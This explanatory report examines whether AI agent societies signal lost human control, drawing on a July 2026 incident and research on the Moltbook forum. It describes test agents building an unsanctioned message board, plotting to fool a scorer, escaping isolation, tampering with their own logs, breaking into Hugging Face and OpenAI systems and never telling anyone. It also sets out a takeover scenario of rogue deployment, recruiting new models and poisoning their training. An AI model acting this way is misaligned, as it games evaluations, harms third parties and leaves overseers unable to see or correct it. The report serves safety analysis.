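# AI Agent Societies and Human Control: When Autonomy Becomes Loss of Control

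## What agent societies are and why they raise the question of control

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. Most agents today combine a language model, the kind that powers chatbots, with software that lets it search the web, run programs, send messages or make payments. An agent society is a large, lasting population of agents that interact under shared rules and show patterns of behaviour as a group. In 2026, agents posted on their own forums, divided up work and followed common conventions, sometimes without anyone asking them to.

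People disagree on whether agent societies mean that humans are losing control. Much of the disagreement arises because "agent", "society" and "autonomy" each have several meanings. Control here means people's ability to set a system's goals, see what is happening, and change or stop the system in time.

### Agents, instances and principals

Computer scientists have never agreed on one definition of an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that senses its environment and acts on it, including a thermostat. A much stricter definition from 2023 requires the system to keep working towards goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified its behaviour in advance. Current arguments about control concern agents in this stricter sense.

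Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to book a week in Lisbon for her family for less than 2,000 euros. The assistant compares flights and hotels, checks the dates against the school calendar and pays. She is its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The running copy of the model that works on her trip is an instance. The company behind the assistant may be running thousands of other instances of the same model, each on a different customer's errand. Her agent then writes to the hotel's booking agent to ask for a lower rate. The two agents now form a multi-agent system, which is any set of agents that affect one another, whether or not they share a goal. They may even be instances of the same model, although one acts for the woman and the other for the hotel.

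*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper with no experiments, distinguishes between an agent's principal and its owner. The principal can revoke the agent's mandate, the authorisation that sets out what it may do. The owner keeps the agent running and can shut it down. In the holiday example, the woman can call off the trip, but only the company that hosts the assistant can switch it off. When one agent passes a subtask to another, it becomes the delegator, while the principal is still the person at the start of the chain. These distinctions hardly matter for one assistant booking one holiday. But when a thousand agents pass work to one another, the person with the authority to object may be many steps removed from the person able to intervene, and neither may know what the agents at the end of the chain are doing.

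### Four properties of an agent society

A multi-agent system can be as small as two agents negotiating over a hotel room. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) from the South Korean university KAIST define a society much more strictly, requiring four properties: individualised objectives, rules and governance, autonomy, and scale and complexity.

Agents have individualised objectives when each pursues its own interests, or those of its user, independently of any goal of the system as a whole. Lee and colleagues contrast two systems to explain this. In the first, a planner, an executor and a reviewer write software together. Each exists only to help get the code written, so the team is the smallest unit that acts independently. In the second, agents trade in a market, each to maximise its own profit, and can comply with the market's aims, ignore them or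 undermine them. The traders' objectives are individualised even though all of them seek profit, because each trader can pursue its own profit even at the expense of the others or of the market itself.

The contrast matters for control, although Lee and colleagues do not frame it that way. Whoever changes the coding team's goal changes what all three agents do. No one can redirect all the traders in the market this way, because each may have a different principal, and the market's operator can only change the conditions under which they trade.

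Lee and colleagues cover those conditions under a property they call rules and governance. The platform that hosts the agents must set what they may do and what information they can see, resolve conflicts, and impose consequences for violations. Agents scattered across the open internet that interact through improvised channels are not a society by this test, however often they do so.

Autonomy here means that the agents make most of the decisions themselves, though a user may still give them a high-level goal. Lee and colleagues illustrate the requirement with the trading algorithms used on financial exchanges. These programs interact at scale under strict rules, and each serves the profit of a particular firm. But they execute strategies that people wrote beforehand, so if there is a society, its members are the firms.

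The scale and complexity criterion requires a large population whose members interact over time and produce emergent behaviour, meaning patterns that nobody can infer by examining the members individually. Three agents negotiating a price are too few to meet it. Commercial chatbots serve billions of people but don't meet it either, because they form no lasting relationships with one another.

Lee and colleagues claim that no valid agent society exists yet. Simulated towns and social networks give agents cooperative goals or rules fixed by the designers. Simulated markets have competing agents, which have colluded and divided markets between them, but often only two agents take part at a time. Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents, has enough agents, but its public posts don't show how far they made their own decisions and how far people prompted them. This missing evidence doesn't show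 that the agents lacked autonomy, so the case against Moltbook is weaker than it may sound. Lee and colleagues also allow that a valid society may need properties beyond their four.

Other writers use the word more loosely. *What Do We Need for an Agentic Society?* (Ko and Jin, 2026) applies it to everyday objects that share what they sense and act together, and describes a scenario in which such objects notice that a teenager is being bullied and is depressed. These objects can fail by raising false alarms, by waiting on one another until none acts, or by relying on a corrupted member. *NO CONSUMER SEEK IDEA* (2026), from the newsletter Policy Tensor, calls a group of OpenAI test agents an "agent society", although the group formed on a message board and was most active for less than a week. A group can escape its operators' supervision without passing all four KAIST tests, so this report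 also uses the term for these looser cases.

### Three meanings of autonomy

According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy is a key property in every definition of an AI agent. They define it as the ability to work out and carry out a series of actions without step-by-step guidance. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes five levels of autonomy by the role the user still plays, and it treats the level as a design decision separate from capability. A developer can make even a very capable model check with the user at every stage.

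In a stronger sense, autonomy means choosing one's own goals. A 1997 definition, one of seven that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collected, describes an agent as acting "in pursuit of its own agenda". *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments whose scenarios vary autonomy as a mixture of freedom from outside control and the generation of one's own goals and means. Combining the two may suit an experiment on human judgement, but an analysis of control needs to consider them separately.

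The remaining meaning is that people can no longer correct the system. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) opposes systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints, because they could override human control. It favors semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but its source is a 2025 paper that predates the incidents that started the current debate.

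A driverless taxi has a great deal of autonomy in the sense of working without step-by-step instruction, but none in the other two senses. It chooses the route, changes lanes and brakes for a cyclist without consulting anyone, and it would be useless if it had to ask. But the passenger chooses the destination, and the company that runs the taxi can order it to pull over. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, makes the same point about robots, which may plan their own routes and still need authorisation before a manipulation that could endanger someone.

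An agent can also be autonomous in one of the two stronger senses but not the other. Ferreira gives the example of a game-playing agent that trains against itself. It has no principal and pursues its own objective, yet its owner can shut it down. An agent can also become a control problem without having goals of its own. If the holiday assistant kept paying for hotels after the woman had cancelled, she would be unable to correct it, even though it was still pursuing the goal she gave it.

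Delegated autonomy is an agent's freedom to choose the means, and sometimes the smaller goals, within limits that a principal has set and can change. Agents are independent when they continue on their own course despite their principals' attempts to correct or stop them. Delegated autonomy can satisfy the autonomy that Lee and colleagues require of a society. A population could therefore pass all four of their tests while every agent in it remained open to correction, and a small group that fails the tests could be independent.

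### How the question arose

In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues built a small simulated town of 25 agents that woke up, cooked breakfast, went to work and started conversations with one another. By 2025 other researchers had extended the approach to 10,000 simulated agents. Moltbook, which opened on 28 January 2026, took the idea outside the laboratory by letting people's own AI assistants post there, while humans were supposed only to watch. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) recounts how, from May, agents that OpenAI had assigned to timed web research found a way to write on a dormant German-language programming wiki, where they made about 17,000 edits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July roughly 1,200 OpenAI test agents that were supposed to be isolated built a message board inside a shared software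 repository, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The wiki and the board were both unsanctioned channels, which are ways for agents to communicate that their operators neither provided nor approved.

Simon, who studied human communication in disasters before turning to these incidents, warns against confusing three questions about such organisation with one another: whether a group coordinates well, whether the beliefs that guide it are accurate, and whether its actions stay within authorised bounds. Skilful coordination alone is therefore weak evidence about control, since a group could coordinate just as well on work its principals wanted done.

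### Four views and three disagreements

Some observers hold that self-organising agents already show control being lost. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell spoke in November 2026 of "significant loss of control events". Others hold that people still run the apparent societies, because human owners set the agents up and write their instructions, and much of what looks like self-government reflects those choices. Another worry is that control can be lost without any agent rebelling. Bariach and Law (2026) write in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that aligned agents do not necessarily make an aligned collective. Still others find some independence for AI communities acceptable, at least where people keep an effective power to intervene.

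*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* raises a related but more radical option, which is to accept a future that humans do not control and try to make it a good one. It judges a good result very hard to secure.

The four views part on three points:

- how to define control over a system of many agents, given that a person might be able to stop any one of them and still be unable to stop the group;
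- whether groups of agents acquire goals and norms that nobody chose;
- whether people could still stop or redirect an agent society once it was running.

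## The view that self-organising agents already show control being lost

The case that people are already losing control rests mainly on the events of one week in July 2026. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another, divided up work, made their own rules and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI did not learn of it until days later. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a research group that studies the risks of advanced AI, investigated the incident with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on ways to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy. They published their findings on 26 August, and both sides draw on them.

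### How the message board began

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of computer security skills. In each task, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each in its own closed environment. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the later attack were instances of a single research model, which OpenAI did not intend to release and describes as "highly-persistent". The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in public use.

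ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks were unintentionally unsolvable, because the specified flaw in those programs offers no way to reach the flag. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in a shared software repository. Late on 8 July, one of them, which named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

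Agents in training at OpenAI had used message boards since May, and in early July their traffic caused an outage. OpenAI investigated and on 6 July moved to a fresh copy of the repository, which unintentionally erased the messages. Two days later, new agents had built another board. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview with one of the investigators, host Dwarkesh Patel infers from OpenAI's report that the staff who dealt with the outage knew about a security hole but not about the messages. On this account, OpenAI could not see what its agents were doing from May until after the attack, so it already lacked one part of control.

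Within an hour of the first message on the new board, an agent proposed a way to work out any task's flag without solving the task. Another agent soon confirmed that it worked. Submitting those flags would have earned a passing score. The agents held back because they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and expected a scorer to read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but hundreds of agents spent the next four days working on ways to fool the one they expected.

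### Coordinators, recruiters and rules

On the morning of 9 July a second agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget, which determines how long an agent can keep working. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes so that it could take over the research. The new agent became the board's main coordinator. In its written reasoning, which the investigators could read, it noted too many duplicate efforts and decided to delegate. It sent hundreds of assignments, and METR estimates that it accounted for about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received an assignment that traced back to the coordinator.

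These figures show that the coordinator had influence, but not that the group had a single chain of command. Other agents issued about nine in ten assignments even when the coordinator was busiest. Switching off the coordinator would probably have slowed the group without stopping it.

The agents also made rules for sharing tools and files. They used a HOLD to ask others to leave something alone and a VETO to block a proposal, and the owner of a resource decided who could use it and when. In one case, a team had agreed that only the owner should write to a shared file. The file vanished and the owner stopped answering. Another agent had a copy, but before restoring it, the agent looked up how the team had handled an earlier absence. It then announced a countdown and restored the file only after the countdown passed without a veto. The owner later returned and thanked it.

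Other cases went less well. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and then went ahead. Some agents ignored holds, and one overwrote another's work despite a HOLD.

New conventions spread by imitation. The first agent to set up a personal mailbox, on 9 July, never received a message in it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first attempt, had the same idea, and others copied it. On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another's name, and some agents responded by signing their messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had sent them. By that evening at least 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. The group would fail the KAIST test for a society because no platform set or enforced these rules, and that absence of outside control is also what worries people who see control being lost.

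Some of the group's experiments could make an agent fail its own task. An experiment might crash the agent that ran it, or produce results only after that agent had submitted its answer and stopped. The coordinator therefore appointed long-running agents as recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer. One volunteer agreed but then tried to put the experiment off for two hours. Another agent told it that it had nothing to lose and that the result would help hundreds, ending with "please honor commit". The volunteer wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but ran the experiment anyway. In an earlier case, an agent tried to trigger a restart of its own environment and never reported back. Others on the board then warned everyone not to try it again.

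The sacrifice was often smaller than it looked. Agents that had seen a worked-out flag expected the scorer to fail them whatever they did, and they described themselves as "poisoned". An agent with no chance of passing gives up little by volunteering. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment backed out when its turn came, because it judged the benefit to others too small for the risk. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the altruism "was not absolute", and that agents would accept a loss for a large benefit to the others but not for a small one. Even so, the investigators found little sign of free-riding, and many agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks.

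Over the week, the agents got past their isolation and tampered with the records of their own actions, though only on a small scale in the cases METR could detect.

### Why agents joined the attack

The attack on Hugging Face began as a side project. Some agents hoped to find records of earlier test runs there, which might reveal how the scorer worked. Early on 11 July, one of them found a way to read files it was not authorised to access. METR found that the share of the board's active agents taking part then rose from about 20% to over 90%. By the afternoon, roughly 60% of the board's messages and files concerned the attack.

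The investigators had an AI model label the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
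| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is large. That gap matters for how Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, interprets the incident. In *Import AI 471*, he calls the agents' communication and selflessness its most frightening parts, and argues that AI systems coordinate better and much faster than people. The speed is clear from the record, but the quality of the coordination was uneven. Agents duplicated one another's work, overwrote it, and spent days on a check that did not exist. Selflessness mattered a great deal in the risky experiments, but in the attack itself, most agents were after something that could help them pass.

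The agents also knew they were breaking the rules. METR examined a sample of transcripts and found no agent that thought the attack was an intended part of its task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Another recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part. A third kept using stolen access but refrained from restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines.

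The group had standards of conduct, but they permitted breaking into a company while forbidding an email to ask for access to a dataset. One agent wanted to email the dataset's owner and first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating a person into giving something away, and the first agent obeyed. The veto came under the same name that an agent had used earlier when it found the stolen Hugging Face logins and the first way into the company's files.

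No agent told a person what was happening. Across all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six in which an agent considered it. One reasoned that reporting was not its task, another that there was no user to tell. Cotra pointed out on the Dwarkesh Podcast that agents had internet access by then and could have sent an email. Patel had earlier argued that a conspiracy among AI agents would collapse as soon as one of them reported it, and he now says he was wrong. He argues that the agents were mostly copies of one model working from similar instructions, so nearly all of them were inclined to join for the same reasons. If he is right, the attack's participants, about 700 in all, did not decide independently. The group would then be less like a human society than the talk of recruiters and vetoes suggests. It would also lack a safeguard, because relying on one agent to report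 another works only if the two differ.

### How far to trust the reconstruction

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Platformer, a technology newsletter, notes that no rule required OpenAI to make this much public. OpenAI set the dates in scope and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, but METR says the removals took out nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. METR also says that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside researchers affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but that it stands by its substantive claims.

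A more unusual weakness is that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although instances of the same model had taken part in the attack. They used it because there were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. The model made mistakes that the investigators caught only late, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR warns that the resulting analysis may present the agents' motives too favourably and exaggerate how impressive and coordinated they were. METR found no case in which the model lied, but it is not confident that it would have noticed one.

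The strongest evidence for this view is the agents' organisation, so the most damaging objection would be that their coordination was exaggerated. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the team at first could not tell whether the holds and vetoes did anything or were "some sort of weird play-acting". An early set of transcripts covered only about 30% of the agents on the board. On their third visit, the investigators had transcripts covering well over 90% of the board's activity, so they could trace who proposed a project, who worked on it and what it achieved. Those traced projects are much better evidence of organisation than the terms the agents used.

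The investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had withdrawn it, even from its own researchers. So nobody outside the company could repeat the test with solvable tasks or with a model that had learned to cooperate less.

### From a message board to a takeover

Clark quotes Cotra's judgement that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure is her sense of how far the agents' motives and achievements had come, not a measurement or a probability. The takeover she has in mind would begin inside an AI company.

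On the Dwarkesh Podcast she compares the incident with the cheating that researchers knew about six months to a year earlier. In a typical earlier case, a single agent that had to write software edited the tests so that its program would pass, a scheme that took minutes. METR's own evaluations had found more ambitious attempts that lasted hours. In July, agents spent days on projects that might have needed weeks to produce results. They also acquired better internet access and other general resources in case they proved useful later. The agents took risks for one another, which let the group learn things that no single agent could have found out.

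Cotra then turns from today's agents to later models. The July agents could work only within the runs and budgets that people had given them. A slightly more capable group that obtained an employee's permissions inside an AI company could start new agents itself and leave their monitoring switched off. Cotra calls this a rogue deployment. Its members would have no test to complete and no budget to conserve. Whenever the company produced a new model, they could contact it and instruct it to join them, or tamper with its training data beforehand to make it loyal. They could also mislead the AI systems that staff use to investigate problems. Staff might attribute the resulting errors to ordinary sloppiness, especially as they handed more research to AI. Once governments and armed forces depended on the company's models, whoever controlled the company would also have power far outside it.

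Cotra expects the first step to be possible within about six months unless security improves dramatically. She argues that even if no present model is capable of a takeover, coordination among present agents would be enough to weaken people's control over later models, which could then take power.

Events after 13 July lend this some support. The investigators did not examine that period, and Cotra and Patel rely on OpenAI's report for it. According to that report, agents turned to OpenAI's own networks between 13 and 19 July and gained full administrative access to a research cluster. Cotra understands that agents based on a different model found the earlier group's messages and built on them to replace the programs under test with easier ones, which the earlier group had tried and failed to do. Knowledge had therefore passed from one group of agents to another, based on a different model,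 through a record that no person had set up.

The later agents had found notes that were useful for a purpose they seem to have shared already. Nothing in these accounts indicates that the earlier agents altered the later model's training or changed its goals, so this falls well short of corrupting a successor.

Cotra herself says the most comforting fact in the record is that the agents paid almost no attention to people. Those that entered OpenAI's cluster were so conspicuous that its security staff soon shut them down. She regards this as luck. The agents planned around an automated scorer because a paper had described one, and she thinks they would have planned just as carefully around human reviewers if the paper had described those. Her claim is plausible, since the same models can discuss people's motives at length when asked, but it is untested, and outside researchers cannot test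 it without access to the main model.

### How much came from the test and the training

Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* collects reactions from before the investigators published their findings. One contributor, David Spies, blames the test, ExploitGym. He thinks it makes an agent guess which of several solutions the designers had in mind and fails it for guessing wrong, so stealing the answers becomes the sensible strategy. The investigation undercut much of this argument. METR found that the instructions clearly limited each agent to one specific flaw, and the agents already had their answers when they attacked Hugging Face. A broader point from Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter, holds up better. He argues that if training tasks have similar defects, models will learn that cheating succeeds where honest work fails.

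The impossible tasks probably mattered. Cotra said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the overwhelming majority of agents active on the board had an impossible task. She also mentioned a separate case from OpenAI in which an agent lacked a tool it needed for a biology task, and it too broke out of its environment and cheated. That suggests the trigger was the impossibility of the task, not its connection with hacking. The German wiki also supports this, since the agents there were not working on a security task, as the political blog Lawyers, Guns & Money stresses.

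The July findings have limited application because most of the tens of thousands of agents never found the board, and those that did had usually been searching for a way to cheat. The 90% that joined the attack came from this unusual group, so the figure cannot be used to predict how an ordinary agent would respond to an invitation. But people outside laboratories also often ask for impossible things without knowing it, and an agent that responds by breaking into other systems is hard to control wherever it works.

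The agents' training weakens the claim that they organised themselves. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain settings, which might explain why they treated messages from strangers as instructions. The investigators did not pursue this because it was outside the scope of their inquiry. Citing OpenAI's report, Cotra adds that training runs had rewarded agents for cooperating through an approved tool, and that some runs appear to have rewarded them for using message boards like the one in July. Agents may therefore have joined the board so eagerly out of trained habit. She doubts that training could have taught them the whole plan, because no training run involved a campaign against Hugging Face.

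Cooperation that agents learned in training is easier to explain than a society that formed spontaneously, but explaining it does not restore control. OpenAI had trained its agents to cooperate for its own purposes and failed to foresee where they would do so. Laboratory experiments on group norms are relevant to how much of this behaviour comes from the group and how much from its individual members.

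The agents' shared aim also came from people. Every agent was trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set, and even the attack served that aim. The agents chose their own methods, including some that their instructions ruled out. On this evidence, OpenAI lost control over the agents' methods well before it lost control over their goals. The closest thing in the record to a new goal is the acquisition of general-purpose resources, which the agents still justified as possibly useful for cheating.

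Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research warned in July against concluding that current alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make models behave as intended, had failed. He suspected that OpenAI had not applied them to some of the models involved, and he feared that people worried about AI would look foolish if they claimed too much. The investigation did not settle whether OpenAI had applied them. METR understands that the main model was not trained to comply with every request or built to display dangerous behaviour, but OpenAI withheld some details of its training. The incident is strong evidence about what that model did in those conditions and weaker evidence about models that OpenAI prepares for release, although instances of one released model also took part.

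According to Astral Codex Ten, the economist Tyler Cowen takes the limited damage as good news. Alexander replies that a patient whose first symptom of cancer is a mild cough should not conclude that the cancer is mild. His analogy assumes that the danger will grow, as cancers usually do. That is a fair assumption about the agents' capabilities, which have improved steadily for years. Whether the damage grows with them also depends on how quickly companies secure their systems and repair their training, and one incident is weak evidence about that.

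### How the attack ended

Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The agents had not been discussing an approaching deadline, so METR thinks some outside process ended their runs, but it does not know what the process was. Activity fell sharply. The next day Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. One of them considered getting new credentials but decided to wait. Another assumed that the service was overloaded and would recover. A third told the board that its login no longer worked.

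The week offers little evidence on whether the agents would have resisted their own principal, because OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening and so did not try to correct them. Hugging Face did try to remove them, and found it harder than the agents' mild reactions suggest. Patel, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, quotes the company's technical report as describing a "self-respawning fleet" spread across 11 of its machines. Hugging Face had to wipe and rebuild one of its core clusters.

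The budgets are the best evidence that people still had power over the group. Agents planned around them constantly, and a large part of the attack ended when the runs did. Cotra believes that the agents lacked the permissions to start more copies of themselves during the week she studied, and that they would probably have used them if one agent had found a way to get them. From the start, OpenAI could have ended every run. The coordinators stopped on 12 July, and OpenAI did not work out that its own agents had carried out the attack until about a week later.

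## The view that people still run the apparent agent societies

The view that people still run the apparent agent societies rests mainly on research into Moltbook, a forum that one person built and where others sent their agents to post. By contrast, nobody at OpenAI invited the July agents to talk to one another. Moltbook attracted worldwide attention in early 2026, when its agents seemed to be founding a religion and plotting against humanity. Researchers who looked more closely found people behind much of the activity.

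### How an agent comes to post on Moltbook

Entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a site like Reddit where agents post, comment and vote in topic-based communities called submolts. According to *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026), Schlicht wanted his own agent to do more than answer email, so he and the agent wrote a site where bots could spend their spare time together.

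Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, a free program by the developer Peter Steinberger. It runs on the owner's computer and gives a language model access to the owner's files and messaging apps. The owner describes the agent's character in a file called SOUL.md, which sets its tone, interests and limits, and then tells it to join Moltbook. The site supplies a second file, SKILL.md, with instructions for using the forum and suggestions for posts, such as something the agent helped "your human" with that day. From then on the agent can post without further prompting. A timer called the heartbeat wakes the agent at intervals of four hours or more. The agent then reads what is new, decides whether to post or comment, and goes dormant again.

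To post on Moltbook, an agent sends a text command to the site's programming interface, along with a key that identifies the agent. A person who has the key can send the same command. Reece Rogers, a journalist at Wired, got onto the site by copying the commands that agents use. A post could therefore come from an agent acting on its timer, an agent whose owner had just told it what to write, or a person typing, and readers had no way to tell which.

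### What alarmed observers and what the first checks found

The religion, Crustafarianism, centred on lobsters and the moulting of shells, and had five tenets and a scripture called the Book of Molt. Other agents complained about their owners, published manifestos declaring humanity obsolete, or discussed a private language that people could not read. Elon Musk saw "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, was just as excited at first, but later called the site a "dumpster fire".

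Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, soon discovered that anyone on the internet could read and change the site's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million registered agents. The database also exposed the agents' keys, so an outsider could have posted as any of them. Gal Nagli of Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, found that several of the most widely shared screenshots came from marketing accounts or showed posts that never existed.

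The ratio of 88 agents per owner, calculated from Wiz's figures, is misleading. The site did not limit how fast one person could register agents, and Nagli told his own agent to register a million, as Huamani reports. If the total includes that million, one researcher's test produced most of the supposed population.

### Telling prompted posts from scheduled ones

An owner count does not measure how many posts the agents made on their own. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026), at Tsinghua University, tried to work this out from the timing of posts. An agent on a heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, whereas an owner may tell it to post at any moment. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. The result, called the coefficient of variation, is zero for an agent that posts exactly every four hours and rises as the gaps vary more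 relative to their average. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and the rest as mixed.

Li published one version of the study on 7 February and another, with more data, on 12 February. The results changed considerably.

| | 7 February | 12 February |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 10 days | 14 days |
| Agents in the data | 22,020 | 55,932 |
| Posts needed to classify an agent | 3 | 5 |
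| Agents classified | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Mixed | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced | 36.8% | 54.8% |

The later figures are the ones to use, but they cover only the 18% of agents that had posted at least five times. Li attributes the change to the longer period and to leaving comments out of the calculation. In the earlier version, Li also found that agents that posted at irregular times were more likely to post advertising and to have owners with no followers on X, which seemed to confirm that irregular timing meant human involvement. Neither link appears in the later version.

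Timing doesn't reliably show whether a person is directing an agent. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts at random about half the time would have a coefficient of variation of about 0.7, so Li's method would class it as mixed even though nobody prompts it. Regular timing may also come from a simple script that posts an owner's advertisements. The agents Li classed as autonomous made a median of 11.3 posts a day, although a four-hour heartbeat allows only six visits, so some of them were probably not following the standard heartbeat.

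### The shutdown as a natural experiment

With the other evidence gone, Li relies on what happened after the exposed database forced Moltbook offline on 31 January. When the site came back on 3 February, it had reset every agent's login. Li treats this as a natural experiment, an event that affects two groups differently without any researcher arranging it. Owners who were prompting their agents by hand would notice the problem and log in again, while agents that ran on a timer would stay silent until their owners remembered them. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% of agents overall.

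The study also gives a contradictory explanation, which weakens this apparently strong confirmation. Elsewhere in the later version, Li writes that agents on timers needed no new login and returned before the human-run ones. Li uses this to explain why the autonomous share rose from 9.2% around the time of the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after the restart. The 87.7% and 36.9% figures are also unchanged from the earlier version, although Li had since reclassified the agents. Li's timestamps indicate that the site was down for about 68 hours, not the 44 given in the study.

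The shutdown may also have produced the pattern it was meant to test. An agent that posted 21 times, exactly every four hours except for one 68-hour gap while the site was down, would have a coefficient of about 1.9 and count as human-influenced, although no human had intervened. In the first version, Li describes the calculation without mentioning a correction for this. Without one, almost any agent that posted both before and after the shutdown would look irregular, and the agents that came back fastest probably included many of these.

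The same flaw would inflate the headline figure of 54.8%. Between 7 and 10 February, well after the restart, 39.3% of classifiable agents looked autonomous, more than double the share for the whole fortnight. Short periods bias the result the other way, because an agent can keep an even rhythm for three days and lose it over two weeks. People clearly prompted many of the agents, but Li's data are not enough to determine what share.

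### Where the alarming posts came from

Li also looked for the first post on each of six themes that had drawn attention: consciousness, Crustafarianism, hostility to humans, cryptocurrency, secret languages, and agents' habit of writing about "my human". None of the first posters had clearly autonomous timing. This is weak evidence, although it has featured prominently in the case against Moltbook. Li could classify only four of the six posters, and only about 15% of all classified agents counted as autonomous, so four agents picked at random would include no autonomous one about half the time.

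All six themes became rarer after the restart. Posts hostile to humans fell the most, from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%, and Li infers that people had been sustaining the theme. But "my human" also fell, by a factor of nearly four, even though that phrase came from the site's SKILL.md file. Fashions on a new website also fade quickly. The origin of "my human" is better evidence than its decline for the view that people still run these societies, because what looked like a shared custom among agents was in their instructions from the start.

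The strongest finding concerns four accounts that wrote 32.4% of all the comments collected up to 5 February, nearly all of them on that day. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person ran all four with a script. Their comments were more varied than usual, which might instead mean that several people ran the accounts, but in either case somebody was using them to flood the site.

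*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) lists the highest-scoring posts on Moltbook. Three of the top four call for agents to awaken or break free, and they came from three of the same four accounts. Each had more than 580,000 points when Moltbook had fewer than 28,000 active agents by the study's count, and another agent had published working code for cheating the voting system. These posts were therefore probably part of a spam campaign that used fake votes.

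### Nine days of posts and little conversation

Zhang and colleagues used an archive that other researchers had compiled by watching the site without taking part. It covers 28 January to 5 February and contains 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments by 27,269 agents. On 5 February, the site claimed to have more than 1.6 million agents.

Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference, but most of it probably arises because the site and the study counted different things. The site counted every registration, including any that Nagli's agent had made in bulk, while the study counted only agents that left a trace of activity, of which no more than 10,037 were active in any one day. The first version of Li's study found a similar number for about the same period, 22,020 agents with 18,651 owner accounts. Most agents that took part therefore seem to have had an owner account to themselves, so Nagli's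 description of fleets of bots fits the registrations better than the conversation. However, nearly a third of those owner accounts had no followers and may have been throwaways.

The archive contains many signs of human direction. Activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, which Zhang and colleagues take as indirect evidence that owners were running most agents interactively. Another explanation is that OpenClaw runs on people's own computers, which they may switch off at night. The evidence of shared control is stronger. About 13.7% of the agents had numbered names, duplicate posts or closely matched hours of activity that suggested a common operator. In the largest case, agents using 136 names posted an identical cryptocurrency command 2,411 times.

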